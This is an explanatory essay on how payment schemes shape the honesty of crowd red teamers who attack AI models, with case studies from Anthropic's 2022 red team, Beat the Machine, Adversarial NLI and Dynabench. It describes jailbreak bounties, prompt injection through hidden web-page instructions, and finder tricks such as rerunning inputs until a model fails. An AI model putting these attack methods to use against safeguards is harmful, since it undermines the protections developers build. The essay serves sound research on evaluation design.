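# Paying crowd red teamers so that they report honestly

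## What crowd red teamers are paid to report and how payment can distort it

In AI, red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems do some of this work with their own staff. They also pay outsiders to do it, sometimes hundreds at once, which is called crowd red teaming. Some companies were already paying crowdworkers for it by mid-2022. Interest grew sharply late that year, when new chat interfaces let anyone attack a model in ordinary language, without programming. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 early attackers that winter, including a penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Since then the work has become more organised. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical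 problem* (2024) describes companies moving it from employees to outside data-work vendors, often overseas, while specialist firms and public events supply other attackers.

Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (April 2024), distinguish four roles. The finder attacks the system and submits a finding. The judge, who may be a person or a program, decides whether the submission counts as a success. The organiser recruits both, provides the platform and pays. Rehse, Valet and Walter think the developer, who built the system under attack, should be independent of the other three. In practice, one company often fills several of these roles, and some exercises ask finders to judge their own results.

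A submission contains at least an input and the output it produced. The input may be one message, a long conversation, or a document planted where the system will read it. Somebody then checks the output against the success criterion, which is the written rule or scoring program that defines a success. Organisers use accepted submissions to fix particular faults, to train the model against similar attacks, or to estimate how often it fails. The harm from a false report depends on how it is used. An engineer might lose an afternoon looking for a fault that does not exist. False reports are more serious in a failure rate estimate, because they make the estimate wrong and a company may use it to decide whether to release a model.

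### What organisers pay for

The broadest survey of current practice comes from Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, who reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Software does the attacking in 190 of them and people do it in 38. The review lists monetary incentives for twelve of those 38 and non-monetary ones for two. The other 24 appear under neither heading, which probably reflects thin reporting more than unpaid labour, since the reviewers had only public documents to go on. The sums range from $38 for a brief session in a Korean study of stereotypes to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. (The professionals were attacking computer systems in competition with an AI agent, so theirs is a neighbouring kind of job.)

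Some organisers pay red teamers for their time. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven experts, recruited through a specialist company, worked 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour including whatever the company kept. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model, so each successful attack cost about $52.

Other programs pay for successful attacks. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here means an input that defeats the safeguards across a set of biology questions, and the company may give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. Contests pay by rank. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the top seven competitors received between $250 and $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful prompt on each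 challenge received another $200. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) tied bonuses to a score for how harmful each output was, and in some conditions weighted that score by how new the output was.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, combined base pay with a pooled bounty for 127 remote workers. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a model version and a task type. For each combination, the organisers put $30 per assigned worker into a pot, and everyone who succeeded split it. Most combinations had 17 workers and therefore a $510 pot. On the weakest model, where 36.2% of assignments ended in success, about six of the 17 workers would get $85 each. On the strongest, where 7.1% did, a single winner might keep the full $510. Workers thus earn more for breaking harder targets, and the organisers don't have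 to price each target in advance. The split also discourages workers from sharing tricks, since a lone winner who helps a colleague succeed halves their own bounty. Guo and colleagues wanted this effect because shared tricks would make individual workers look more capable than they were.

Money is only part of why people red team. Most of the attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed worked in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun, or because they worried about the harm these models might do. Some did it professionally, and one hoped to be hired for it. Many mentioned social credit, including one whose post about having ChatGPT rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached some 100,000 people. The researchers recruited people who posted their attacks publicly, so the result may not hold for someone working through tasks on a crowdsourcing site. Organisers still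 appeal to such motives. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, told participants that their contributions "could play a key role" in helping safety measures keep pace with AI capabilities. They also used a language model to grade applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited those who scored high.

### Two reports and one condition

Every payment for a successful attack depends on the finder's report that a particular input produced a particular output and on the judge's report that the output is a violation. Either report can be false while the other is true, and preventing one kind of false report may not prevent the other.

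The finder's claim has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone reports. If the attack took place on the organiser's own platform, the log contains it. If the finder worked elsewhere and pasted in a transcript, the organiser has to rerun the input, which can mislead because a language model's output is partly random. Honest mistakes are also likely, since most of the people Inie and colleagues spoke to had no structured way of recording their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should.

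The judge's verdict is harder to check because whether an output is a violation can depend on the setting. Rehse and colleagues observe that invented facts may be acceptable in a chatbot for writing fiction but not in one that discusses political news. Some organisers avoid this difficulty by choosing tasks that a program can mark. Guo and colleagues used rules such as never printing a certain word, and they left jailbreaks out of the dataset because no simple program could grade them. This makes verdicts consistent, but it limits testing to misbehaviour that a short program can recognise. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* used automatic scoring, with human judges for appeals. When finders rate their own success, paying them for it would let them set their own pay. Rehse and colleagues argue that organisers can hardly pay for success at all in that case.

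Suppose that a finder has something she could send in. Let B be the bonus for an accepted submission, p the chance that the judge accepts it, and c the cost of submitting: mostly the time it takes to write up, plus any discomfort about lying or risk to her reputation. If she cares about nothing else, she submits when

p × B > c

Whether the finding is real affects the condition only indirectly, to the extent that judges accept real findings more often or red teamers feel worse about reporting false ones.

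Suppose the bonus is $30, a write-up takes fifteen minutes, and the finder values her time at $12 an hour, so c is $3. The judge accepts 90% of real findings and 20% of fabricated ones, so a real finding earns 0.9 × $30 = $27 on average and a fabricated one 0.2 × $30 = $6. Both exceed $3, so both are worth submitting. If a real finding also takes two hours to discover, the honest finder earns $27 for two and a quarter hours of work, or $12 an hour. The fabricator skips the search and earns $6 every quarter of an hour, or $24 an hour. Over a forty-hour week, the honest finder submits about 18 reports and has 16 accepted, while the fabricator submits 160 and has 32 accepted. If the crowd consists of one of each, two-thirds of the reports the organiser pays for are false, even though the judge rejects four fabrications in five.

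Raising the bonus makes this worse. Fabrication is unprofitable only when the judge's rate of false accepts (payments for submissions that do not meet the intended criterion) is below c/B. In the example, that threshold is $3/$30, or 10%, and a $300 bonus would lower it to 1%. The threshold is also 1% for a $50,000 prize if a report takes $500 worth of somebody's time to write. An organiser who wants to attract better finders with larger sums therefore needs a more accurate judge or a way to make rejected reports costly, such as the audit penalties discussed in a later section.

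In this example, one finder's earnings do not depend on what the others do, so fabricating is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays at least as well as any alternative whatever everyone else does. Under pooled bounties and ranked prizes, the best choice can depend on other people's choices, so the relevant concept is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. An equilibrium can be dishonest. If every judge in a group approves everything and the organiser pays them for agreeing, a judge who starts reading carefully only loses money.

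### Ways to game the payment

Outright fabrication means submitting a claim that the finder knows to be false or has not checked. It is easiest when the organiser never sees the attack happen. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might show that a model is safe enough to release, describes a less obvious form. Its finders have to extract particular information from the model, but some may already know it or be able to look it up, and could then submit it as the model's answer.

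A borderline submission, by contrast, contains a real output that arguably or only technically meets the success criterion. The same safety case warns that finders might type the forbidden answer into their own message and get the model to repeat it. The output would match the marking scheme but reveal nothing, so the paper advises organisers to detect and disallow this. Companies also try to exclude weak cases by rule. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) excludes reports in which a model merely uses rude language or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine. This removes the most common trivial claims, but someone still has to decide what counts as easy to find.

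Finders can also earn more by submitting near-duplicates. A finder who has one attack that works can change a noun and submit it again, or copy an attack that someone else has already reported. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) saw crowdworkers do something close to this, filling in the blanks of a fixed template to produce many attacks with little thought about whether any was useful. This was a sensible response, since the workers' pay rose with the number of tasks they finished per hour. Such submissions may all be truthful, but they lack variety, and the workers' pay did not depend on variety. *An Example Safety Case* suggests limiting finders to one submission every five minutes, which would slow someone submitting rapid guesses but would not affect the fabricator in the example, who takes fifteen minutes.

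The templates illustrate a general problem. When pay depends on one measured feature, people put less effort into the unmeasured ones, because time spent on those earns nothing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety faults, but warned that poorly specified bounties could create perverse incentives.

In the last trick on the list, a finder runs the same input many times and submits only the run in which the model failed, without making any false statement. An input that makes the model fail once in twenty tries on average has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in twenty runs, and the resulting transcript looks the same as one from an input that works every time. Guo and colleagues, who logged every attempt, found that workers succeeded against the weakest model on 36.2% of their assignments but only 1.5% of individual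 attempts, making about 33 attempts per assignment. An organiser who receives only the successful transcripts can't calculate either rate.

OpenAI's bounty addresses this by requiring that an attack on its agents through third-party text (such as instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads) be reproducible at least 50% of the time. How well this requirement screens out unreliable attacks depends on how many times the company reruns each one, which its announcement doesn't specify. An attack that works one time in five would pass a two-run test 36% of the time and a ten-run test about 3% of the time.

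### Finds that never arrive

Payment can also fail in the opposite direction, when finders withhold real faults or report them late. Under the submission condition, if the bonus is small or the judge rejects too many true reports, p × B drops below c and a real finding goes unreported. A finder on a flat wage has no bonus to gain, so only diligence or fear of losing her job makes her report anything.

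*An Example Safety Case* gives two further reasons why finders might hold back findings. Those who work for the developer or own shares in it may not want to get in the way of a release, and those on long assignments get bored. The paper's hypothetical developer therefore forbids finders to own its shares, pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, drops those who do much worse than their peers, and pays members of the public only for requests they get the model to fulfil. The paper bases these reasons on incentives and does not count actual cases of withholding.

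Red teamers can also earn more by delaying a report. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, the increase also covered GPT-5.5, a model already being tested at the lower reward. Anyone who had been holding back a working jailbreak would have gained $25,000 by waiting, though nothing suggests that anyone did. In the contest with a prize for the shortest prompt, competitors could take the $200 from each other by finding a shorter one, which gave them a reason to hold back their best entry until near the deadline. Waiting is risky because another finder may report the fault first or the developer may fix it by accident. Inie and colleagues' interviewees described prompts as fragile, since one that worked one day might not work the next.

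For an organiser who wants faults to fix, a withheld finding delays one repair. Withholding is more serious when red teaming is used to set an upper limit on risk, as in the safety case, because it lowers the estimate. A bored or conflicted red team then produces the same low figure that testing a safe model would. Fabricated successes make a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution.

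## Flat pay and self-rated success: Anthropic's 2022 crowd red team

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic ran a crowd red team with no bonus for successful attacks. The red teamers rated their own results. The models they attacked are long obsolete, so the failure rates are little help in judging current systems. The exercise is still a useful baseline for how a crowd behaves when success earns nothing extra.

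Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for the study described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Of these, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from Upwork, a site for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so the piece rate met California's minimum wage, then $15. The workers produced 38,961 attacks for at least $60,000, or about $1.50 each.

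Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried to make it "behave badly", choosing the more harmful of two replies at every turn. The assistant was one of twelve models (four types in three sizes), and the worker didn't know which. After each conversation the worker rated the attack from 0, not successful, to 4, very successful. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful. Their ratings clustered at the ends of the scale, and they rated about 35% of attacks as successful. Each self-rated success therefore cost about $4.40, compared with roughly $52 for the experts in *Render Before Reading*. Weaker models and a looser standard of success probably explain most of that gap.

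### Paid by the set

A Mechanical Turk worker had no financial reason to lie about success, since a self-rating of 0 paid the same as a 4. Workers could, however, earn more per hour by finishing sooner. At $8.50 a set, someone who took half an hour earned $17 an hour, and someone who took ten minutes earned $51. The fill-in-the-blank templates described in the previous section made the work faster. One template, a request for an insult, had two blanks, one of them for a letter of the alphabet, so each word that fitted the other blank yielded up to 26 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues warn in the dataset's documentation that many such attacks are redundant, though they don't say how many.

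This suggests that, without a success bonus, workers gamed the system by submitting more attacks rather than by exaggerating their quality. The study can't confirm this because no group of workers received a bonus for comparison. The public dataset allows a partial test because it marks which attacks came from Upwork, where workers were paid by the hour. If piece rates caused the templates, they should be rarer in the Upwork attacks.

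About 80% of the attacks came from some 50 workers. They averaged roughly 620 attacks each, or 125 sets, worth between $900 and $1,200 at the Mechanical Turk rate. The other 270 or so workers averaged fewer than 30 attacks. The habits of those 50 people largely determined what the dataset contains, though prolific workers were not necessarily gaming the pay scheme, and many said they enjoyed the task. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful replies, but flat pay gave them nothing extra for it.

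### How far the reviewers agreed

Anthropic then tested whether other people would call the same attacks successful. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random, 500 from attacks on each of two versions of its largest model, and had three reviewers rate each one on the same scale from 0 to 4. The reviewers were Upwork freelancers earning at least $20 an hour. Content moderation specialists had recommended paying for time because quotas add to the stress of reading disturbing material. Paid this way, reviewers also gained nothing by hurrying or by favouring either verdict.

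Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that judges would reach by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same verdict, and P_e is the share who would have agreed if the judges had given the same mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when all the judges agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

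Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the impression that raw percentages give. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd annotators read conversations between AI agents. Pairs of annotators agreed on 68% of questions about which tactics the agents had used, for a kappa of 0.27. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a scoring program's findings were correct, but kappa was only 0.14, because annotators approved most of the findings and two annotators would often have agreed by chance.

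For the 2022 attacks, Fleiss's kappa among the finder and the three reviewers was 0.32. This measure treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 0 and 4, so it understates agreement on a five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), kappa rose to 0.49. It rose to 0.55 when they also left out the finder's rating.

If the reviewers called 35% of attacks successful, the same share as the finders did, two reviewers would agree by chance about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they actually agreed about 80% of the time. Three reviewers with two possible verdicts either all agree or split two to one, and in a split panel only one of the three pairs agrees. An 80% agreement rate therefore implies that about 30% of the panels were split. If a single judge decided payment, the outcome for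 those attacks would depend on which reviewer judged them.

Some of this disagreement was about facts. The researchers doubted that crowdworkers could judge the quality of a model's instructions for making a weapon or a drug. They also found 916 attacks that sought personal information, and when they checked the replies, some of the addresses were made up. A crowdworker who rated such an attack 4 could have sincerely believed that it had succeeded.

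A written definition of harm might help judges agree, but it could also change what red teamers submit. Feffer and colleagues tested this by having software carry out 22,500 simulated attacks, using variants of five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm. The five sets also differed in many other ways, and the researchers caution that the definitions may not be the cause.

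### Two measures of success

Anthropic also measured success without relying on the finder's rating. It used the workers' choices between pairs of replies to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmless a reply is, and gave each attack the score of the assistant's worst reply. Attacks that finders rated as more successful tended to score as more harmful, but scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating.

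By both measures, giving a model example conversations with a well-behaved assistant made little difference, and models that generated sixteen replies and offered only the two with the best harmlessness scores were hard to attack. The measures disagreed about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means training a model to earn high scores from the preference model. By the harmlessness score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the finders' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

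The paper's main result, that larger RLHF models are harder to red team, therefore depends on the score alone. That score may be misleading because these models were trained to do well on it. The self-ratings are no more reliable, because finders may have judged success differently from one model to the next.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains how this kind of conflict can arise. If s is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that a judge recognises and f the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts, the measured rate averages

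t × s + f × (1 − s)

When t or f differs between two equally vulnerable models, the models get different results. In the paper's example, two systems with the same true rate have measured rates of 60% and 46%. This problem has persisted since the 2022 models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring identical outputs and found that the choice could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

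All this disagreement arose while the ratings had no effect on pay. Suppose Anthropic had added $1 for every conversation that a finder rated 3 or 4. An honest finder with a 35% success rate would have earned an extra $1.75 per set, while one who rated everything 4 would have earned an extra $5 without fabricating a transcript or doing more work. Reviewers disagreed with each other too often to have proved that any one rating was a lie, although a long run of inflated ratings would have stood out. The bonus would also have made the ratings unreliable as research data.

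### Paying for time and separating the roles

In a 2024 exercise reported in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues), Google DeepMind used separate judges and paid participants by the hour, at local living-wage rates, so that there was "no incentive to rush". The 225 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues averaging 16 turns, whereas most of Anthropic's had four or fewer. Pay doesn't explain the whole difference, since the instructions encouraged 10 to 15 turns. Software also gave each red teamer a random combination of a rule to break, a type of use and, for some rules, a demographic group to target, which makes it harder to reuse a single template.

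Many participants both attacked and judged, but nobody saw the same dialogue twice. Two annotators rated each one on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If they were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. DeepMind kept all three ratings instead of replacing them with a majority vote. (Statistical models offer another way to use such disagreement, which a later section takes up.)

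A public exercise run with the US standards agency NIST asked finders to count their own successes and had annotators judge the same kind of attack separately. According to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the exercise used a capture-the-flag format, in which participants compete to reach set goals, and organisers picked the red team for a later event from the 30 top scorers. NIST (2025) converted the finders' counts and the annotators' verdicts on rule violations into risk scores out of 10 for three example applications. The scores were 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89 from the finders' counts, and 3.87, 5.40 and 4.24 from the annotators' verdicts. Finders evidently don't always overstate their success, even in a contest, but the two sets of scores come from different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much finders under-reported.

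More recent agreement figures come from Appen, a company that sells data annotation. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) describes an exercise in which 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts and 17 annotators rated the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5. Annotators could not rate replies to their own prompts. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.80. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

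In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) report that Appen reused the prompts on newer models with nine English-speaking and nine Spanish-speaking annotators. Appen paid them above the local minimum wage, but not necessarily by the hour. Alpha fell to 0.533, while another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, was 0.974. Ford and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the rarity of harmful replies, which makes chance agreement high, and treat AC2 as the better guide.

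That is reasonable for judging whether annotators were careful, but less so for deciding payments. If two judges each flag five of 100 replies as harmful, with two replies in common, they agree on 94 replies, yet kappa is only 0.37. If each flagged reply earned a bonus, they would agree on only two of the eight that either wanted to pay for. AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights Appen used, ratings of 1 and 2 count as about 94% agreement, but Appen counted a 1 as a failed attack and any higher rating as a successful one.

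Judges can agree more often when the question is narrower. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators agreed perfectly on whether a model had refused a request, for all six models in all three languages. Their agreement on whether the reply was harmful was lower, with kappa ranging from 0.66 to 0.98. An organiser could avoid most disputes by paying for every reply that isn't a refusal, but finders would then earn money for replies that are harmless, useless or wrong.

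## Bonuses for fooling a model: Beat the Machine and Adversarial NLI

Some of the earliest schemes that paid crowds to find a machine's mistakes were narrow. They tested classifiers, programs that sort items into a few fixed categories, so a finder succeeded whenever the program chose the wrong one. Although those programs are obsolete, the incentive problem remains. The finder supplied an item, said which category it belonged in, and earned a bonus only if the program disagreed.

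### Paying more for confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tested programs that help keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, so random checks rarely find a hateful page that the program missed. If the program is right 95% of the time, a checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that had passed as harmless, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful.

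The researchers instead asked Mechanical Turk workers to look for pages that the program would get wrong. They paid one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. Separately recruited judges (trained freelancers in the live system, student interns in the experiments) decided each page's true category.

In the first version, finders waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then began showing them the program's answer immediately and giving them provisional points, which turned into cash when a judge confirmed the error. Finders responded by looking for easy mistakes, which were harmless pages that the program had flagged as hateful. The researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that the program had marked as harmless. Some finders also submitted random web addresses and always insisted that the program was wrong.

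Finders submitted these fabrications even though judges inspected the claims. The condition from the first section suggests why. If pasting in an address takes ten seconds and the finder values her time at $12 an hour, each attempt costs her about 3.3 cents. With a 50-cent bonus, random claims are profitable if judges wrongly accept more than one in fifteen. To reduce the cheating, Attenberg and colleagues split the job into two tasks. In one, finders looked only for offensive pages that the program had passed as harmless, so the system could reject any page that the program clearly classed as offensive without sending it to a judge.

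The final version tied the bonus to the program's confidence. A finder earned the full 50 cents if the program was wrong but nearly 100% certain, and proportionally less if it was wrong but 75% certain. Finders also earned a little for a page that the program classified correctly with only about 60% confidence. The aim was to find errors the program made with confidence, since the usual checks concentrate on cases where a program is unsure.

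This scale offers the largest bonus for claims that are easy to fake. A program's near-certain classifications are usually right, so a worker can submit almost any ordinary harmless page and falsely claim that the program got it wrong. These claims therefore need the most accurate judging.

For comparison, the researchers drew a random sample spread evenly across the program's confidence levels, which finds more errors than a plain random sample. For adult content, the program had misclassified 16% of the sampled pages and more than 25% of the pages that the crowd submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. A quarter of the errors that the crowd found were ones the program had made with complete confidence. The errors also followed patterns that a new classifier could learn, so they were not just isolated cases. The remaining submissions, roughly three-quarters of the total,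 include both honest misses and any cheating that the redesign didn't prevent, and the published rates don't separate the two.

### Trying until the model errs

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used a similar bonus to build a test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. In one example, a news story reports that a motorcyclist hit a lamppost, and a worker wrote the statement that the lamppost was stationary. The worker considered this definitely true, the model's answer was "neither", and two other workers agreed with the first.

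Each writer, acting as the finder, received a passage and a target label and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again, with a limit of five attempts in the first round of the project and ten in the second and third. Once the model chose a different label, the writer stopped and explained why the model might have gone wrong.

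Two verifiers then labelled the statement. If both chose the writer's label, it counted as a verified error. If they disagreed, a third verifier broke the tie. Two verifiers who agreed on another label could overrule the writer, and the team discarded statements on which no two verifiers agreed. Writers earned a bonus on top of the standard rate only when the model had erred and the verifiers had confirmed their label. (A later section discusses how to pay verifiers so that they read carefully.)

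The weakness in these rules is that a disagreement with the model can mean two things. Either the model is wrong, or the statement doesn't fit its label. A plainly mislabelled statement should fail verification and earn no bonus, but it still ends the job and can spare the writer as many as nine further tries. An ambiguous statement ends the job too, and it may also earn the bonus. If each verifier independently sides with the writer with probability q, the statement passes with probability

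q² + 2q²(1 − q)

The first term is the chance that the first two verifiers both agree with the writer, and the second is the chance that only one of them does and the third also agrees. A statement that divides readers evenly passes half the time, and one that 70% of readers agree with the writer on passes 78% of the time. A writer who has run out of sound ideas therefore does best with a statement that people could read either way.

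### How many claims failed

The table gives the model's error rate in each round before and after verification, as a share of all statements collected. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

| Round | Claimed errors | Verified errors | Unconfirmed claims | Share of claims that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 11.35% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 8.52% | 51% |
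| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 8.87% | 51% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 9.02% | 49% |

Nearly half of the claimed successes failed. The rates seem to count every try as a separate statement, so a rate per job would be higher. In the first round, for example, writers averaged 3.4 tries per passage, and one error in 3.4 tries is 29%.

The share of claimed errors that failed verification rose from 38% in the first round to 51% in the second because verified errors fell faster than unconfirmed claims. Verified errors fell from 18.3 to 8.1 per hundred statements because the second round used a stronger model, while unconfirmed claims fell from 11.4 to 8.5. The higher share therefore doesn't imply that writers became more careless or dishonest.

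The share of false claims can also rise when the target model improves. Suppose that five of every hundred statements have the wrong label by accident, and that the model gives the right answer to all five. If it errs on 10% of the other 95, writers will claim 14.5 errors on average, of which 34% are false. If a better model errs on only 2% of them, writers will claim 6.9 errors, of which 72% are false. The writers have not changed, so an organiser testing a strong model should expect a larger share of bad claims even from an honest crowd.

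Repeated tries make the problem worse because the job stops at the first apparent success. Against a model that is always right on correctly labeled statements, a writer who accidentally mislabels 5% of her statements has a 23% chance of a false success within five tries and a 40% chance within ten. Frustration may raise her error rate further, since each failed attempt gives her a reason to write statements closer to the border between two labels. A later section covers a similar problem with repeated tries against an automated judge.

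### Mistakes, ambiguity and gaming

None of these figures measures how many writers were gaming the bonus, because a writer who misread the passage can submit the same statement as one who wanted to finish early. When verifiers agree on a different label, the writer probably mislabelled the statement, and when verifiers disagree with each other, the statement is probably ambiguous.

Selecting for a model's failures can raise the share of ambiguous items in a dataset even when nobody has a motive to write them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing datasets, whose writers had not been trying to fool a model, and used a program to remove items that simple classifiers could easily get right. The remaining items included a disproportionate number on which human annotators had disagreed.

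Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) provide a better baseline for ordinary error in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They collected 11,000 statements from each of three groups of workers. The first group wrote without a model, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers in the last two groups earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and passed verification. At least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. The statement was kept only if all three agreed or, after two more votes, four of the five did.

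The researchers discarded 30% of the statements written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the changing one. The adversarial task therefore added only five to seven percentage points to the share that failed when there was no model to fool and no bonus for fooling it. Subtracting these shares from Nie and colleagues' 49% would not give the share due to gaming, because the 49% covers only claimed successes, these shares cover all statements, and Wallace and colleagues also used a stricter test. Still, ordinary mistakes and disagreements could plausibly explain much of the 49%.

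Gaming is easier to spot in one person's record than in a total for everyone. Attenberg and colleagues could spot it because some finders disputed the program's answer every time. An organiser could also give randomly chosen writers a larger bonus and see whether more of their claims fail, though it might also lead honest writers to attempt harder cases.

Verification did remove most of the bad items. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert reviewed 3,200 statements that had passed verification. The expert disagreed with the label on 3.3% of them in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third, and thought that about 3% could reasonably take more than one label. One example was the statement that a 2012 film was seven years old "this year", which depends on when somebody reads it. The review relied mainly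 on one person's judgement, and Williams and Kiela had helped to create the dataset, but Nie and colleagues also found quality problems in only 3% to 4% of a smaller sample.

### The verified error rate as a measure of the model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform where people try to fool current models and others check the results. Its main measure is the validated model error rate, the number of errors that people have confirmed divided by the total number of examples. In 2021 the rate was 33.24% for language inference, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 43.90% for detecting hate speech.

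Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing error rates across tasks, since the models and interfaces differed. Comparing rates within a task can be just as risky. Dynabench listed 170,294 examples for language inference, only about 1,000 more than Nie and colleagues had collected. Even if every additional example had been a verified error, the rate would have risen from 9.52% to only about 10%, so Dynabench's 33.24% must come from a different way of counting.

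The rate also depends on who is attacking and which passages they are given. Nie and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign of a better model only if annotator quality and passage difficulty stay the same. In their third round, the rate was 6.92% on Wikipedia passages but 8.60% once they included news, fiction and other sources. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models more often than crowdworkers do. If a larger bonus attracts more skilled attackers, a model's error rate can rise without any change to the model.

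Checking claims also costs money. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of creating and checking an example for Adversarial NLI at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for the checked examples in two earlier datasets that did not involve fooling a model. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, because writers would need more attempts to find each real error.

The procedure is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because its replies have no correct label to match. Kiela and colleagues suggest, among other solutions, asking the annotator whether the reply is good enough. If that annotator is also the finder, the finder is again rating their own success.

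### Harder or only odder

Verification can establish that the model erred, but the item may still be too strange to be of much use. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in which 741 workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, while others wrote ordinary questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 each time it answered incorrectly, so fooling it five times doubled a writer's pay.

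The bonus depended only on how far the model's answer differed from the one the writer had marked as correct. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of her checked questions were wrong. Some writers still wrote puzzles about the text itself, which the instructions prohibited, such as a question asking for the number "one digit less than the largest number" in the passage.

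The researchers then trained models on equal amounts of each kind of data. One model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored about six to ten percentage points higher on earlier adversarial tests than the same model trained on ordinary questions. On other material, training on the adversarial data usually gave worse results. When the researchers trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of twelve outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. On a set of biomedical questions, the share of exactly correct answers was 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled BERT.

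A random sample of all questions from the adversarial sessions typically made better training data than only the questions that fooled the model. Failed attempts may therefore be worth keeping too, which counts against paying only for successes.

Wallace and colleagues got a better result by continuing for 20 rounds. Ordinary data worked best during the first four rounds, but by the end, models trained on statements written to fool the changing model made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than models trained on ordinary data. They also did better than models trained on statements written to fool the fixed model. Retraining may have helped because workers couldn't keep earning money from a trick once the model had learned it, as they could with a fixed model. The experiment used only ten passages, and the expert test used the same ten, so the advantage may not carry over to other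 texts.

Adversarial items can also be misleading when organisers use them to compare models. On Nie and colleagues' second-round test, RoBERTa, the type of model that writers had been trying to fool, scored 19.3%, while BERT, an older model with similar training, scored 32.6%. RoBERTa did better than BERT on ordinary language inference tests. Phang and colleagues likewise found signs that such datasets are unfairly hard for the model that their writers attacked. Kiela and colleagues recommend using several different models as targets, so that the items depend less on the quirks of any one model.

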